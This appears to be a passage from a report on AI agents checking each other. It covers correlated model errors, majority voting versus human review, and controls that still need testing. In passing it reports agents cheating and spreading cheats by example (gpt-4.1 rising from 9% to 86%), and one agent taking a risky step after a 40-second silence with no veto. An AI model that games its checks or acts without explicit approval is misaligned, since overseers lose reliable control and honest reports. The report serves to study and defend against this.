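On these assumptions, voting still roughly halves the error rate, but using different model families lowers it by less than one further percentage point. Gorbett and colleagues' measurements are consistent with that: both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in mixed pairs. With a second method, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a company would gain more from choosing accurate checkers than from buying them from different suppliers. These figures come from detectors that read the internal activity of 15 open-weight models. The models' written answers had a similar average correlation, 0.25.

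Kim and colleagues' *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result. It is the source of Reid and colleagues' figure that when two models both err, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On the benchmark behind that figure, sharing a developer raised this agreement by only about two percentage points. More accurate models agreed on more of their errors, so the problem may not disappear as models improve.

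Adding more agents does not necessarily help. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine AI judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges would. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often failed to select that answer.

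Whether models fail together also depends on the task. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compared 67 models and found that they almost never all failed on the same multiple-choice question. They sometimes all failed on the same open-ended mathematics or code problem, and no voting method can recover a correct answer that no model gave. Correlations between pairs of models underestimated these joint failures by a factor of at least 2.5. A company that compares its checkers only in pairs could therefore underestimate how often all the checkers in a larger panel will fail together.

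A model's confidence is a poor way to spot mistakes it shares with other models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) examined 46 difficult questions and found that models from two providers were often confident in the same wrong answers. The sample is too small to show how common this is.

Instead of taking a majority vote, a system could send a case to a person whenever its agents disagree. With three independent checkers that each err 10% of the time, a person would see 27% of cases, and the checkers would agree on a wrong answer in 0.1%. The panel of nine judges would do much worse, because they were all correct on 29% of items and all wrong on about 5%, which would leave 66% for a person to review. If the judges gave the same wrong answer whenever all nine were wrong, about 15% of their unanimous verdicts would be false.

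These studies support the Five Eyes agencies' decision to require human approval as well as agreement among agents for high-stakes actions. They give weaker support to relying on agreement alone for moderate-stakes actions. Agreement can reduce scattered errors, but a company should measure its whole panel's error rate before deciding how much to trust it.

Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check that works without knowing the correct answers. The furniture maker could ask each agent separately whether a bank account matches the one on file and whether it differs from it. If two agents say yes to both questions, both must be wrong on the same question. But the check misses the error if both wrongly say that the account matches and does not differ, because those answers are consistent.

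In all these experiments, the models only answered questions, but most company agents also take actions. The experiments also didn't include anyone who tried to deceive the models. A fraudster can choose which invoice to forge and look for text that misleads every checker, so the error rate under attack could be much higher than the average.

When agents must agree before acting, the wording of the rule can matter as much as the models. On the Hugging Face message board, one agent proposed a risky step and said it would go ahead unless another agent vetoed it. It went ahead after about 40 seconds without a reply. A company's rule should require explicit approval from named agents and treat silence as a refusal.

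### Recommendations that still need direct tests

METR, Vaid and the studies of shared errors did not test mutual authentication, registries, limits on delegation, taint tracing, trust scores or System Theoretic Process Analysis. The lack of a test matters less for certificates and access rules, which engineers have long used in ordinary software, and for delegation limits, which a company can check by having one agent attempt a forbidden transfer.

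Trust scores need testing most, because a poorly designed score could make matters worse. In Vaid's teams, a score based on accepted work would have risen each time an agent cheated and fallen when it was honest. Agents on the Hugging Face board could have earned good scores from each other by sharing useful ways to cheat.

Caps on interactions also look weak against behaviour that spreads by example. When Vaid added a single accepted cheat to the record, gpt-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%. A cap low enough to prevent one exposure would prevent the agents from working together. Caps remain useful against runaway loops and high costs, which Vaid did not study.

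A company could adapt Vaid's design to test its own controls by putting one improperly approved payment in the shared record, running the agents on similar cases, and then repeating the runs with that entry removed. Vaid typically used 84 agents in each condition. If 40 of 84 agents made the same mistake with the entry present and only 4 did with it removed, the company would have good evidence that hiding such entries from agents works in its system. If the numbers were 6 and 4, it would need many more runs to tell whether the control had any effect.
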